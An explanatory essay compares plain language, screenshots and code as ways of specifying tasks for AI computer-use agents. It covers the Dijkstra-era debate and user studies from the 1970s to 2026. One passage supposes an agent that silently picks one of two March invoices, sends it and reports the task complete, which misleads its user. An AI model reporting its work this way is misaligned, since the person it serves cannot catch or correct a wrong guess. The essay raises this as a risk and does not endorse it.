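# Natural Language, Screenshots or Code: Specifying What an AI Agent Should Do on a Computer

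## What does it mean to specify what a computer should do?

A specification is a statement of what a computer should do. In the broad sense, it can be a forty-page list of requirements or a request typed into a chat window, and it need not be in prose. For example, a person who wants the newest invoices at the top of a spreadsheet can ask for that in a sentence, provide a screenshot of a sheet that already looks right, or demonstrate the task by sorting one sheet herself while software records her clicks. She can also write code in a programming language, whose rules determine what the machine does at each line.

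For most of the history of computing, a sentence like this went to a programmer, who turned it into code. It can now also go to a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software through the graphical interface, the windows, buttons and menus that people use. The agent reads the screen, clicks and types, and sometimes runs code. Because no programmer translates the request, it matters much more which form of specification people can get right.

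### Instructing and judging

Engineering standards have long treated a specification as a way both to tell someone what to do before the work starts and to decide afterwards whether the work is right. ATIS, a standards body for the American telecommunications industry, defines a specification in its glossary as a technical requirement together with the procedures for determining whether it has been met. In a definition from the engineers' association IEEE, reproduced by the software company Squoring, a specification only "often" includes such procedures.

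In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) apply this division to systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI models behind chatbots and most current agents. In their terms, a statement specification describes the task, and a solution specification lets a user verify the result. For a radio, the circuit diagram describes what to build, and a technician can check the result against the expected voltage and current at various points in the circuit. For a program, a requirements document describes what to build, and a user can check the result with tests that each pair an input with its expected output.

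One text can occasionally both state a task and provide a way to check the answer. Stoica and colleagues give the example "Solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can substitute an answer back into the equation. Substitution exposes a wrong root, but a person who receives only x = 0 may never notice that 1 and −1 are missing. More often, a clear request comes with no means of judging the answer. Someone who asks "What is the longest river in the world?" is unlikely to know that "Mississippi" is wrong. A user who asks for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style may not know what a good result looks like before seeing one.

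A form that makes it easy to instruct an agent may not help much in judging its work, so a person can reasonably use different forms for the two, as researchers who test computer-use agents usually do. In *OSWorld* (2024), a collection of computer tasks for testing these agents, every task comes with a prepared starting state and a checker, a program that inspects the result and returns pass or fail.

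### Outcome and procedure

A specification can state the result someone wants or the steps that lead to it. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the difference with a circle. One can define it as all the points at an equal distance from a given point, or one can tell a person to hold one arm of a compass still and rotate the other until it returns to its start. Simon called the definition a state description, which gives the criterion for recognising the thing, and the compass instruction a process description, which gives a means of producing it. Pictures and blueprints are state descriptions, and recipes are process descriptions. Simon regarded much of problem solving as translating a state description into a process description.

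A computer-use agent has to make that translation whenever a person states only an outcome. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for agents that operate phones, words one food order in several ways. The procedural version lists the steps: open the McDonald's app, go to the menu page, search for the Filet-O-Fish meal, pick a medium Coke Zero among the beverages, choose "No Ice" under "Customize", and then check out and pay. The goal-oriented version asks for the same meal and drink, with no ice, but leaves out where to find these options in the app.

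The goal-oriented version still mentions searching, adding to the cart and paying, so the two versions differ in degree. A purely outcome-based version would describe only a paid order for one such meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. To write the procedural version, someone has to know that the ice option is under "Customize", and the instructions become wrong if the restaurant moves it. The procedural version is also less useful for judging whether the agent succeeded. An agent can carry out every listed step and still end with the wrong order, say because the cart already held something, and only a description of the outcome would reveal the error.

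### One task in three forms

Software testers routinely write the same task at several levels of detail. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) describes the usual industrial sequence, in which a scenario expresses what a user wants, a tester refines it into a test case in plain language, and a programmer turns the test case into a script. In the paper's example, a user looks for news about a project named ARTEMIS on the website of Clermont Auvergne University in France. The script uses Selenium, a library that lets a program operate a web browser. An "assertion" in a test is a claim that must hold for the test to pass.

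| Part of the task | One-sentence scenario | Five plain-language steps | Selenium script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open the university's English website | Open the same website | Start Firefox and load the same address |
| First move | "Search for a page" | Click on "European University" | Click the link in the fifth item of the first list in the header's navigation bar |
| Second move | Not stated | Click on "ALL NEWS" | Click a link that sits inside ten nested containers in the main part of the page |
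| First assertion | Not stated | The page has links | Collect all links, with no separate assertion |
| Second assertion | The page has "news related to the ARTEMIS project" | The page has links with the term ARTEMIS | The text of at least one link contains "ARTEMIS" |

The scenario specifies the site, the subject and little else. A reader could use the search box or browse the menus, then stop at a list of headlines or open an article. The reader must also decide whether an item about a partner project counts as "related". Anyone who has heard of the project could write the scenario without having seen the website, and it would still be valid after a complete redesign.

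A person writing the five steps must have clicked through the site, but she does not need to know how to program. The steps describe the route using the words visible on the screen. They also change the criterion from "news related to" the project to "links with the term ARTEMIS". An article about the project under a headline that does not name it would no longer count, while a link to an ARTEMIS contact page would. The wording does not settle whether the term must be in capitals, or whether the plural "links" requires more than one.

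The script settles both questions. It is written in Java, which distinguishes capitals from small letters in this comparison, so "Artemis" fails, and a single matching link is enough to pass. The script loses nothing by omitting the assertion that the page has links, because a page with no links cannot contain a matching one. But nobody asked for a rule about capitals. The programmer had to adopt one, perhaps without noticing, because the language has no way to leave the matter open. The resulting code is exact, but it specifies something narrower than what the person wanted.

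The script also leaves out the link names "European University" and "ALL NEWS", and identifies each link by its position in the page's underlying structure. If the university inserts a new entry ahead of the fifth menu item, the script will click on the wrong link. Writing such a script takes someone who knows Java and Selenium and has inspected the page's source. Salva and Taguelmimt say that this work is time-consuming, that the code is hard to maintain when the interface changes, and that functional tests are often neglected as a result. In their experiment, they instead give the plain-language steps directly to an AI agent.

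### The loop of a computer-use agent

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026), describe how such an agent works in the notation of agent theory. A person gives an instruction *i*, meaning a specification that the agent receives before it acts. At each time *t* the computer is in some state, of which the agent receives only a partial view, the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. A screenshot, for instance, shows the window in front and none of the processes running behind it. The agent then chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. In the simplest case the choice depends on those two inputs alone:

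*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π( · | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *i* )

Here π is the agent's policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and ~ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities. This is one reason two runs of the same instruction can differ. The action changes the screen, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a step limit. Practical agents add a memory of earlier screens.

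The observation can be an image or text. The main textual form is the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. Such text can include useful names for things, but Sager and colleagues point out that real websites and programs often supply it incompletely or inconsistently, and they recommend that general-purpose agents rely on images. An agent can act by clicking at a pair of screen coordinates, addressing a named element directly, or writing and running a short program.

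Commercial documentation describes the same cycle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, uses the term "agent loop" for the part that repeats without user input: Claude requests an action, and the surrounding application carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use gives the example of instructing a model to open a filter panel if it is closed and then type "penguin" in the search box. The model returns a click at a given point and the text to type, and the application performs both and sends back a new screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends an alternative in which the model writes code that operates the interface. One piece of code can combine several actions with loops and conditions.

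That arrangement again involves a script, but the person who wants the task done neither writes it nor needs to read it. Stoica and colleagues compare LLMs with conventional development more generally. In conventional development, a programmer turns a statement of the task into a program, which then takes an input and produces an output. With an LLM, the user's text contains both the task and the input, and no one has to write the program. All the decisions that the Selenium script forced on a programmer, from the route through the menus to the treatment of capital letters, still have to be made, but the agent now makes them during the run.

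The instruction has no time index in the formula because it stays the same while the screens change. If the instruction leaves out a detail, the agent has to read it off the screen, guess it or ask about it.

### Ambiguity, missing information and constraints

One way a sentence can fall short as a specification is by being ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one reasonable reading. For example, one assertion in Salva and Taguelmimt's tests requires the term "Course" to be "present 4 times". Some models read this as exactly four occurrences and others as at least four, and a single model could change its reading from one run to the next.

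An instruction has missing information when it leaves out a requirement that the person has in mind. "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app", another of the wordings from Sun and colleagues, has one plain meaning, but it doesn't specify the drink or the ice. The app shows the agent the choice of drink, but the ice setting is collapsed and has a default value, so an agent can complete the order without learning that there was anything to ask.

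Underspecification commonly refers to ambiguity or missing information, which often occur together. Stoica and colleagues give the example "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" Venice could be in Italy or California, Paris could be in France or Texas, and the means of transport is missing. Papers use these terms differently. Sun and colleagues label "Order a hamburger meal" ambiguous, although the problem is that the choice of burger is missing.

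Either defect can create a mismatch between what a specification tells an agent to do and how the result is judged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an underspecified instruction may have several valid interpretations while the evaluator expects a more specific outcome. An agent may then do something the instruction allows and still fail the evaluation.

A constraint is a limit on how a task may be done, such as a ban on touching certain files. In *AM-Bench*, a set of agent tasks with deliberately degraded instructions, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the content of an instruction into the goal, the context (which files, sources and tools to use) and the constraints, and make each of these either ambiguous or absent. In one task, the agent must set a directory's access permissions without consulting certain protected profiles and credentials. An agent that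 reads a forbidden credential source has broken the constraint even if the final permissions are correct. Inspecting the directory would not reveal this, so Huang and colleagues check the log of the agent's actions as well as the result.

A short program in OpenAI's guide contains an instruction, a constraint and a check. The instruction is the sentence "Create a visitor badge for Mira." The constraint is a few lines of code that allow the agent only to type the name Mira into one field and click one button. The check is a line at the end that reports an error if the text on the page differs from "Badge ready: Mira". Only the instruction could be written without programming skill.

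## Is plain language a worse way to instruct a machine than code?

People need training to write code but not to write a sentence in plain English. However, they can write a bad instruction in English without noticing. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about which of these facts matters more. At that time, only a few experimental systems accepted English sentences, and only within narrow limits.

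### The case for English

Jean Sammet, who managed programming-language work at IBM, made a "personal plea" for English in *The use of English as a programming language* (1966). She explained her reasons more fully in her book *Programming Languages* (1969). Engineers were building faster machines more quickly than programmers could put them to use. Sammet thought the remedy was to let everybody write their own programs, just as almost everybody drives their own car. She counted mathematical and scientific notation as part of English, so a physicist would not have to spell out a formula in words.

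Sammet did not expect one sentence to be enough. In her example, a user orders the computer to calculate a company's payroll. The first time, the computer starts a dialogue to obtain the missing information. To ask suitable questions, it must already know enough about payrolls and companies.

Frederick Thompson's *English for the Computer* (1966) explains the thinking behind DEACON, an experimental system for working with stored data in English. He claimed that English essentially becomes a formal language, where fixed rules determine what each sentence does, once its subject matter is limited to a few precisely structured categories. Many sentences still had several grammatical analyses, but DEACON could discard a lot of them because two analyses often had the same meaning or one of them made no sense for the data. Thompson expected conversation to resolve the remaining ambiguities, since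 a user who gets an immediate response can rephrase.

Thompson conceded that a program that will repeat the same calculation many times should be written in an algebraic language that allows no ambiguity. He thought English was better for people who were still working out what their problem was, and for military and management staff who needed data for an immediate purpose. He warned that even with the algebraic language, the problem can be defined ambiguously before the programmer starts translating it. For example, the scenario behind the Selenium script for the university website does not define what counts as "related" news.

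### Dijkstra's argument

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programming in natural language was a mistake. His short essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) begins with the common complaint that computers obey instructions even when a moment's thought would reveal an obvious error in them. Machine code, a processor's raw instructions, made this worse because it has almost no redundancy, so a small mistake often produces another valid instruction. Higher-level languages added some protection. For example, a programmer may have to declare that a variable holds a number, and if she later treats it as text, the machine can report the contradiction. Dijkstra considered it a significant improvement that many silly mistakes now led to an error message instead of a wrong answer. But the machine was still a "faithful slave" that would carry out any nonsense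 the rules of the language allowed.

Supporters of English wanted the machine to do more of the work so that people could do less. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across the interface is work too. Changing the interface can increase the work on both sides, so users may not have less to do even if the machine does much more.

Dijkstra then argued that formal notation helps the person who uses it. A formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. His evidence was the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and algebra in the Islamic world died when it returned to prose. Progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz, which let schoolchildren do what had once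 taken genius. On this view, ordinary language feels natural largely because people can easily use it to make statements whose nonsense is not obvious.

Dijkstra's conclusion is more cautious than his title. He doubts that instructing machines in English would make life easier, and says it is his "gut feeling" that such machines would be as difficult to make as to use. The history takes up one paragraph and cites no sources. It is also about mathematics, where symbols make it possible to transform one expression into another by rules, sometimes hundreds of times, whereas a person ordering a meal doesn't transform her sentence in this way.

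John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed in a brief note, *Programming a computer in English* (1990), that even a simple equation becomes harder to understand when rewritten in words. But he added that some aspects of procedures are much easier to convey in natural language than in any programming language, at least between people. He thought the power of natural language came from sources other than its grammar, and he listed people's common sense first among the features worth having. This would explain why imitating English grammar had achieved so little. He compared COBOL, a business programming language with English-like statements, to a tank controlled by reins and spurs.

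Formal rules also catch fewer mistakes than Dijkstra's argument may suggest. David Barstow, who studied software for interpreting measurements from oil wells, gives an example in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984). Seven equations in seven unknowns describe the rock and fluid around a well, and a programmer could solve them and translate the solution directly into code without breaking any rule of algebra or the programming language. An experienced analyst would still consider it the wrong program, because two of the equations are only rough approximations and it is better to analyse the rock separately from the fluid.

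### Easy to write and easy to get right

In an aside, Dijkstra observes that some people found error messages they could not ignore more annoying than wrong results. He suspects they were confusing the ease of programming with "the ease of making undetected mistakes".

The remark distinguishes between how easy a form of specification is to write and how easy it is to get right. A form is easy to write if a person can quickly produce something the machine will accept. It is easy to get right if the machine then does what the person wanted, or if she finds out in time that it did not. Removing an error message always makes a form easier to write, but whether it also makes the form easier to get right depends on what the machine does with the input it used to reject.

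Sammet and Thompson favoured English mainly because it is easier to write, though both relied on dialogue to help get the instructions right. Dijkstra objected almost entirely because instructions in English are harder to get right. But code that is hard to write is not necessarily easy to get right, as Barstow's equations show. In *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming* (1967), Mark Halpern complained of "easy antitheses between natural sloppiness and formal precision". He thought it far from clear that a notation modelled on mathematics would solve any pressing problem in practical programming.

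### A working system and three objections

Alan Biermann and Bruce Ballard of Duke University answered the critics, including Dijkstra, with a system people could use. Their paper *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980) describes the Natural Language Computer, or NLC, which carried out typed English commands on tables of numbers. The paper also lists three standard objections to programming in English.

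One objection was that if a machine understood only part of English, its users wouldn't know which part. They would have to learn a long list of acceptable words and phrases, which would be harder than learning the simple syntax of a programming language. J. A. Moyne had argued in *Simple-English for Data Base Communication* (1977) that English-like languages are normally harder to learn and use than openly artificial ones. Biermann and Ballard addressed the problem with two rules. Users could refer only to what was on the screen and ask for simple operations on it, and they had to begin every sentence with an imperative verb.

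This partly worked. NLC accepted 55 ways of wording "Double the first row in matrix 1", including "Divide row 1 by 0.5", but rejected the same command with "please" in front. It could also double each entry in the first column, but not the first entry in each column. Starting with "please" breaks the rule about verbs, but neither rule would lead a user to expect the column failure.

Another objection was that English is vague. Biermann and Ballard offered the command "Square the sixth positive entry in matrix M", which is clear and probably shorter than the equivalent code. In their experience, English was as precise as its user wanted. That seems right for tables of numbers, where "row", "entry" and "positive" have settled meanings, and it fits Thompson's claim about restricted subjects. With other subjects, the user first has to realise that precision is needed, as with the capital letters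 in "ARTEMIS".

Critics also said that English would be too wordy. Biermann and Ballard compared twelve English sentences for a standard matrix calculation with a longer program in PL/I, a programming language of the time, and found that English was not generally longer. They proposed letting users type a formula where that would be shorter.

In this comparison, though, the English spells out every operation, whereas everyday requests are short because they leave things out. When Barstow examined existing oil-well programs, he found that only about a quarter of the calculation code in a typical program dealt with the central model. The rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water fills more than 100% of the available space. One expert can describe the model to another without mentioning most of this, because both already know it. Barstow concluded that a system would need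 the same knowledge before people could talk to it that way.

NLC's best protection against mistakes was that users could see what each command did. The system executed each command immediately on sample data and marked every changed number with an asterisk, and the user could undo a step with "Backup". One of the paper's examples contains a typo, "Add y to thee zero entries". The spelling corrector's candidate corrections for "thee" included "the", which would change all the zeros in the table, and "three", which would change only three of them. The user could tell from the asterisks which had happened.

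In April 1979, 23 students from a first programming course tried NLC alone in a room, after a short tutorial and some exercises. They typed 1,581 sentences while solving their problems, and NLC processed 81% of these immediately and correctly. It rejected the rest, about half because of its own limitations and half because of student errors. The 81% applies to single sentences, so we can't infer from it how many students ended up with a correct program. But when NLC failed, it usually rejected the sentence, which the student could hardly miss.

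### What language models change

Users of a language model no longer have to learn which sentences the machine accepts, but they still can't be sure how it will interpret them. It can accept a phrase such as "present 4 times" and misread it.

Unlike Dijkstra's "faithful slave", a language model can often use context to repair an instruction. If someone asks for "the March invoce" to be sent to Ana, a conventional program that looks for a file of that name would stop with an error, while an agent can recognise the misspelling and find the invoice. But if there are two invoices from March, the agent might pick one, send it and report that the task is complete, leaving the user no reason to suspect that it may be the wrong one. Higher-level languages had replaced many wrong answers with error messages, and an agent that fills a gap silently can undo that improvement. The agent is useful because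 many of its guesses will be right, but a long run of right guesses also gives people less reason to check the next one.

The point about interfaces and labour is still sound. Writing the request takes less work than it used to, but somebody has to find out what the agent did. An NLC user could do this at a glance, because each sentence changed a few numbers on one screen. An agent may carry out dozens of actions in several programs, and some of them, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. We cannot infer from Dijkstra's premise whether the user saves work overall, because that depends on how easily she can check the result.

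Agents still use formal notation when they write code to operate an interface, and the programming language still catches some contradictions within that code. It cannot detect that the agent misunderstood the request, just as it cannot detect that a human programmer misunderstood a customer. Sammet noted in 1969 that there was no formal way to define the intent of a program, and that in practice people call a program correct when its answers satisfy the right people.

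Machines that take instructions in plain language now exist, so Dijkstra's guess about how hard they would be to make has lost most of its relevance, but his guess about how hard they would be to use is still open. He also supposed that if people had only ever had their native tongue for communicating with computers, they might have needed a few thousand years to develop an adequate formal system. Language models do not test that idea, because engineers built them with programming languages.

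Sammet's payroll dialogue is now technically possible, because a current model has enough information about payrolls to generate relevant questions. The dispute is therefore much more a matter of evidence than it was in the 1960s. Sammet saw no end in sight to the disagreement between those who favoured natural language and those who wanted to force users to be rigorous, and she suggested letting people choose and seeing which approach proved more valid. Judging that today requires knowing how often people leave out something essential when they write for a capable reader, and whether they notice. It also requires knowing how often an agent responds to a gap with a question instead of a guess, and how often its user catches a wrong guess. The comparison should be with code as people actually write it, including code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

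## How well do non-programmers write instructions in their own words?

In the 1970s, researchers at IBM began to study how people with no programming experience write instructions. Computers of the time could not have carried out most of what the participants wrote, so the researchers analysed the texts instead of running them. For *Natural language programming* (1981), Miller paid 14 college students unfamiliar with computers to write procedures for searching and updating a company's files.

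### Six problems for a file clerk

The students imagined that they worked in a personnel office with three files. The salary file and the personal file were sorted alphabetically by name. The job file, which held job titles and performance ratings, was sorted by employee number. To find the job title of someone she knew only by name, a clerk first had to look up the person's number in the personal file. For each of six management requests, the students typed steps that a new clerk could follow. Miller asked for detail and required at least five steps per request.

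| Problem | Request | Files needed | Omitted actions, all 14 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List photographers who are rated superior | Job | 1 |
| 2 | List employees who earn more than $8 an hour and are over 50 | Salary, personal | 1 |
| 3 | List employees aged 64 or more with at least 20 years of experience | Personal, job | 13 |
| 4 | List technicians who earn $6 an hour or more, and also unmarried employees who earn less than $6 | All three | 54 |
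| 5 | List employees with the wages due for the last pay period | Salary | 17 |
| 6 | Enter the details of a newly hired employee | All three | 16 |

The students omitted almost no actions in the first two problems. Problem 2 needs two files, but a name is enough to find the right record in both. Problem 3 requires going through the employee number, and the omissions rise to 13. Problem 4 also requires this step, adds a third file, and asks for everyone who meets either of two pairs of conditions. The students omitted 54 actions there, almost four each and more than half the experiment's total.

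Problem 4 also required long answers, but length alone doesn't explain the result. By Miller's count, the students' solutions to Problem 6 contained slightly more actions, but the students omitted only 16. In Problem 4, the steps they most often left out included those for getting from the salary file to the job file or back. Miller concluded that the students had paid too little attention to how the data were organised, and suggested giving beginners functions that don't require them to think about it.

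The "or" in Problem 4 probably contributed too. In an earlier experiment by Miller, *Programming by non-programmers* (1974), people arranged ready-made English commands into programs for sorting names. They did worse when a name had to meet either of two conditions than when it had to meet both, and had trouble with negative conditions. Since Problem 4 combines an "or" with a third file and the detour, we can't tell from the totals how much each mattered.

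Problem 5 is much simpler. It needs one file and little more than multiplying hours worked by the hourly wage, but the students still omitted 17 actions. Most often they left out the step of finding an item, such as the hourly pay, or the multiplication itself. Miller thought they were unwilling to spell out what they saw as a single action, or careless about doing so.

The way the students worked also made gaps hard to notice. They began typing very soon after seeing a problem, showed no sign of having thought through a whole solution, and edited almost nothing except lines that were too long. Almost all were reluctant to write detailed steps, and said the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation.

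### Gaps that a reader can fill

People can sometimes fill in what written instructions leave out. When the students wrote a condition, they said what to do if it was true and never what to do if it was false. Miller informally showed about two dozen other people, none with programming training, part of a procedure in which a clerk was to see if a person's age was greater than 50 and then write the name on a list. When asked what to do if the person was not over 50, nearly everyone answered that of course you go on to the next person. Miller compared this to the instructions on shampoo labels to wet your hair, apply shampoo, rinse and repeat, which would never end if taken literally.

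This check covered a gap that almost everyone fills in the same way. If the instructions didn't explain how to get from a name to a job title, a sensible clerk could probably work that out too, because the files allow only one way to do it. But if the writer forgot to say that the employees on a list must be unmarried, the clerk couldn't learn that from the files. Miller's totals of missing actions don't separate the gaps a clerk could have filled from those she couldn't.

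The students relied heavily on context in other ways. For 42% of their references to data, a reader needed information from outside the step to understand the reference, and for 24% even the preceding step was not enough. Miller thought 42% was probably a minimum, because doubtful cases were scored in the students' favor. The students also tended to give a value without naming its category. One wrote "employees over 50", which a clerk will take to mean age, although the files also record hours worked.

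People also ordered their instructions differently from a typical program. A program usually tests the conditions first and acts only if they are met, whereas people tend to state the main action and add the qualifications afterwards. Miller made up an example about packing Christmas decorations: pack the large red ones twelve to a box, make up 200 boxes, stop at five o'clock if not finished, and be sure to pack only the unbroken ones. Someone who reads to the end before starting can follow this easily, but someone who acts on each line as it comes would have packed some broken decorations before reaching the last instruction.

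Conventional programs also contain many commands that determine which step comes next. In an analysis of FORTRAN programs by Stanford students, 22% of the commands did this, compared with at most 9% of the actions in Miller's texts. Miller's students mostly avoided such commands by giving instructions for whole groups. They wrote "make a list of all employees over 50" instead of telling the clerk to take one record, check it and move on to the next.

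### Describing Pac-Man

Miller's students received each problem as a written request, so they could borrow its wording, and they had to answer in steps. In *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems*, Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) instead showed children pictures of scenes from the video game Pac-Man and had them describe in their own words what should happen.

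Rules or events, such as "when Pac-Man eats a big dot, the ghosts turn blue", made up 54% of the children's statements. Only 12% were step-by-step commands, the form that Miller's experiment had more or less imposed. The children also used "and" to mean a sequence 29% of the time, as in "he eats the dot and the score goes up". In most programming languages, "and" joins two conditions that must both be true, so a literal translation of that sentence would be wrong.

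In a second study, the same researchers replaced the game with tasks on tables of data and included adults as well as children. The participants again tended to deal with groups of items at once, much as Miller's students had done with employees.

These findings are mainly about style. They suggest that conventional programming is difficult partly because people have to write in an unfamiliar form. But a rule can be just as incomplete as a list of steps. For example, the sentence about the big dot doesn't specify how long the ghosts stay blue.

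### Thought or expression?

Miller suggested two explanations for why solutions became less complete as problems became more complex. People may be able to solve complex problems but write down their solutions in a way that is hard to translate into code. Or they may never have formed a complete solution, and what they wrote would then be incomplete in any language. Miller's data were compatible with both explanations, but anecdotal evidence from people learning to program favoured the second.

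The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people know what should happen but express it badly, a more natural form or a more capable reader could solve most of the problem. If they haven't worked out what should happen, something has to prompt them to do so, such as the questions in Sammet's payroll dialogue or the strict rules that Dijkstra valued in formal notation.

Gould and Ascher (1975), in *Use of an IQF-Like Query Language by Non-Programmers*, had already tried to separate the stages. Their language was adapted from one that IBM sold for writing queries, which are questions about stored data. The 13 women who completed the experiment, seven college students and six file clerks, had never used computers. Training took the students 8.4 hours on average and the clerks 14.7.

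Each participant then worked through 15 problems on paper. For each problem, she first wrote a sentence beginning "I want to know" (about 1.5 minutes), then a plan in her own words (about 3.3 minutes), and finally the code (about 4 minutes). Much of the thinking seemed to happen during planning. Some participants kept a finger on one step of the plan while they coded it, then moved on to the next. Participants got 37% of the queries right at the first attempt.

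Gould and Ascher hoped to use all three versions to find out where each coding error had started. They couldn't, mainly because the sentences and plans were ambiguous and some participants gave much more detail than others. When a plan lacked detail, the researchers couldn't tell whether the writer had misunderstood the problem or had understood it but left things out. The plans also resembled the query language the women had just spent hours learning, so they are not a pure sample of everyday English.

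Other results suggest that expression is at least part of the problem. Gould and Ascher mention Miller's finding that people have trouble writing a procedure for an "or" rule even when they have just shown that they can follow the same rule. They evidently understood the rule. However, following a rule one case at a time may take less thought than devising a procedure that covers every case, so the finding doesn't rule out the other explanation.

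Galotti and Ganong (1985), in *What Non-Programmers Know About Programming*, found that people wrote more precisely when they knew that their reader had limited intelligence. So people leave out some details because they assume the reader doesn't need them, not because they can't think of them. They might therefore write less for a reader they believe to be clever.

I would expect both explanations to be right, but about different gaps. </br>

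The students who left out the multiplication in Problem 5 surely knew that wages depend on hours worked, and would probably have added it for a reader who needed it. But a writer has to work out the route to the job file in Problem 4 before she can include it, and the students had little chance to do so because they tended to start typing straight away.

### English against a query language

None of this shows that the same people would do better in code. *An Experimental Study of Natural Language Programming* (Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon, 1983), which tested the Natural Language Computer (NLC), is only of limited help on that question. Its students were already taking a programming course, and its success rate was for single sentences rather than finished tasks.

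Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983), in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, compared SQL, a formal language for querying databases, with NLS, a prototype that translated a restricted form of English into SQL. Staff at New York University's business school needed information about former students and their donations. Eight paid participants with little programming experience received the staff's requests verbally and tried to answer them with one or more queries. Half started with English and half with SQL, and they switched after about six weeks.

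Participants solved 44.2% of their tasks essentially correctly with SQL and 17.1% with English. Jarke and colleagues consider the second period more realistic because NLS had serious bugs at first. In that period, the figures were 50% for SQL and 30% for English. Of the 28 requests that participants attempted in both languages, SQL gave the better result in 17 and English in five, and the two tied in six.

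English queries were easier to write than SQL queries, averaging about 11 words and symbols instead of 34. But participants needed more queries per task in English, about 16 instead of 10, and spent slightly longer on each task, 120 minutes instead of 108.

All eight participants preferred SQL, mainly because it was predictable. A small change to a working English query could make it fail, and NLS gave almost no indication of what had gone wrong. Biermann and Ballard had tried to avoid this difficulty in NLC by limiting users to simple operations on what they could see. When a query failed, NLS users tended to rephrase it, while SQL users more often corrected it and tried again.

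User mistakes, such as typing errors or badly formed queries, were the main obstacle in 35% of tasks with SQL but only 10% with English. With English, missing features of NLS and technical problems with the interface were much more common. The low score for English was therefore largely due to the software. Noisy telephone lines and an overloaded computer added to the problems in both languages.

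The same group had run two laboratory experiments. *Natural Language for Database Queries* (Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues, 1983) describes one of them. Jarke and colleagues graded the queries from all three studies on the same scale. They counted the queries that were essentially correct, and also those with errors they considered correctable.

| Study | English, correct | SQL, correct | English, correct or correctable | SQL, correct or correctable |
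|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 71.1% | 67.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 44.6% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 68.6% |
| Field study | 22.3% | 45.6% | 75.5% | 57.0% |

In the field study, SQL scored far higher than English on the strict count, but English was well ahead on the lenient one. Jarke and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on what one assumes a good natural-language system could correct. The second laboratory experiment, however, favoured SQL on both counts.

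With so few participants, individual differences matter a lot. One person accounted for more than half of the tasks solved in English, and five of the eight solved none. Nearly all the experiments with adults used personnel records, donations or tables of numbers, where what counts as a correct answer is fairly clear. People ordering a meal or tidying a folder may be less sure what they want.

The lenient count also assumes that the better system would correct each query the way its user intended. NLS usually rejected what it could not analyse, so its users knew they had to try again. A system that accepted the same queries would sometimes have guessed wrong, and the scores don't measure how many users would have noticed.

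## Do language models remove the difficulty?

Unlike NLC and NLS, a language model that writes code accepts almost any request and nearly always returns a program. Some people now work with such models without looking at the code. They describe what they want, try the program, and describe what is wrong with it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this "vibe coding" in February 2025.

### Three experiments with novices

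Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 university students in Zurich work on three small web apps this way, among them a meal planner and a scheduler. The students explored a working sample app, with no written description to copy, and the software alerted them if they had missed a feature. They then had to get Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce the app or add something to it.

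A grader rated each core feature, and the students averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Full marks required a feature to exceed expectations, so the score doesn't mean that the typical student built 45% of an app. If the four possible grades are evenly spaced, a feature that met expectations earned 0.67, well above the students' average.

The model can't have been the main obstacle, because the researchers had built the sample apps with the same tool. Several students were close to a solution when they ran out of time. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming, so complete beginners might do worse.

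*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 900 engineering students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Each problem showed pictures of inputs and the matching outputs. The students had to work out the rule and explain it to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that did not receive the pictures. If the model's code failed its tests, they could continue the conversation but not edit the code.

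Of the 920 students who tried the first three problems, 887 solved all of them. On the three harder problems that followed, 876 of 916 students solved at least one, which was enough for their marks. The table covers students whose first prompt (the text they sent to the model) failed and whose prompts the researchers examined.

| Problem | Solved in the end | First prompt did not adequately explain what the program should do |
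|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | 98% | 44% |
| Add up the even numbers | 100% | 73% |
| Find the position of the last zero | 98% | 80% |
| Sort one section of a list | 75% | 93% |
| Fill every row and column of a grid that contains a 1 | 60% | 34% |
| Add two binary numbers | 44% | 58% |

On simple problems, nearly everyone recovered from a bad start. The figures for harder problems are lower partly because some students solved one problem and stopped.

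The participants with the least training were 55 students from a first-year engineering course, most of whom were not taking a programming course. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, gave them 15 minutes to solve eight problems, such as reversing a word or removing some of the numbers from a list. These students also saw only examples of inputs and outputs. They solved about 3.7 of the eight, counting partial credit. Tran and colleagues did not analyse the prompts, so we can't tell what went wrong. Reversing a word is easy for a language model, but two minutes per problem is not much time for a beginner.

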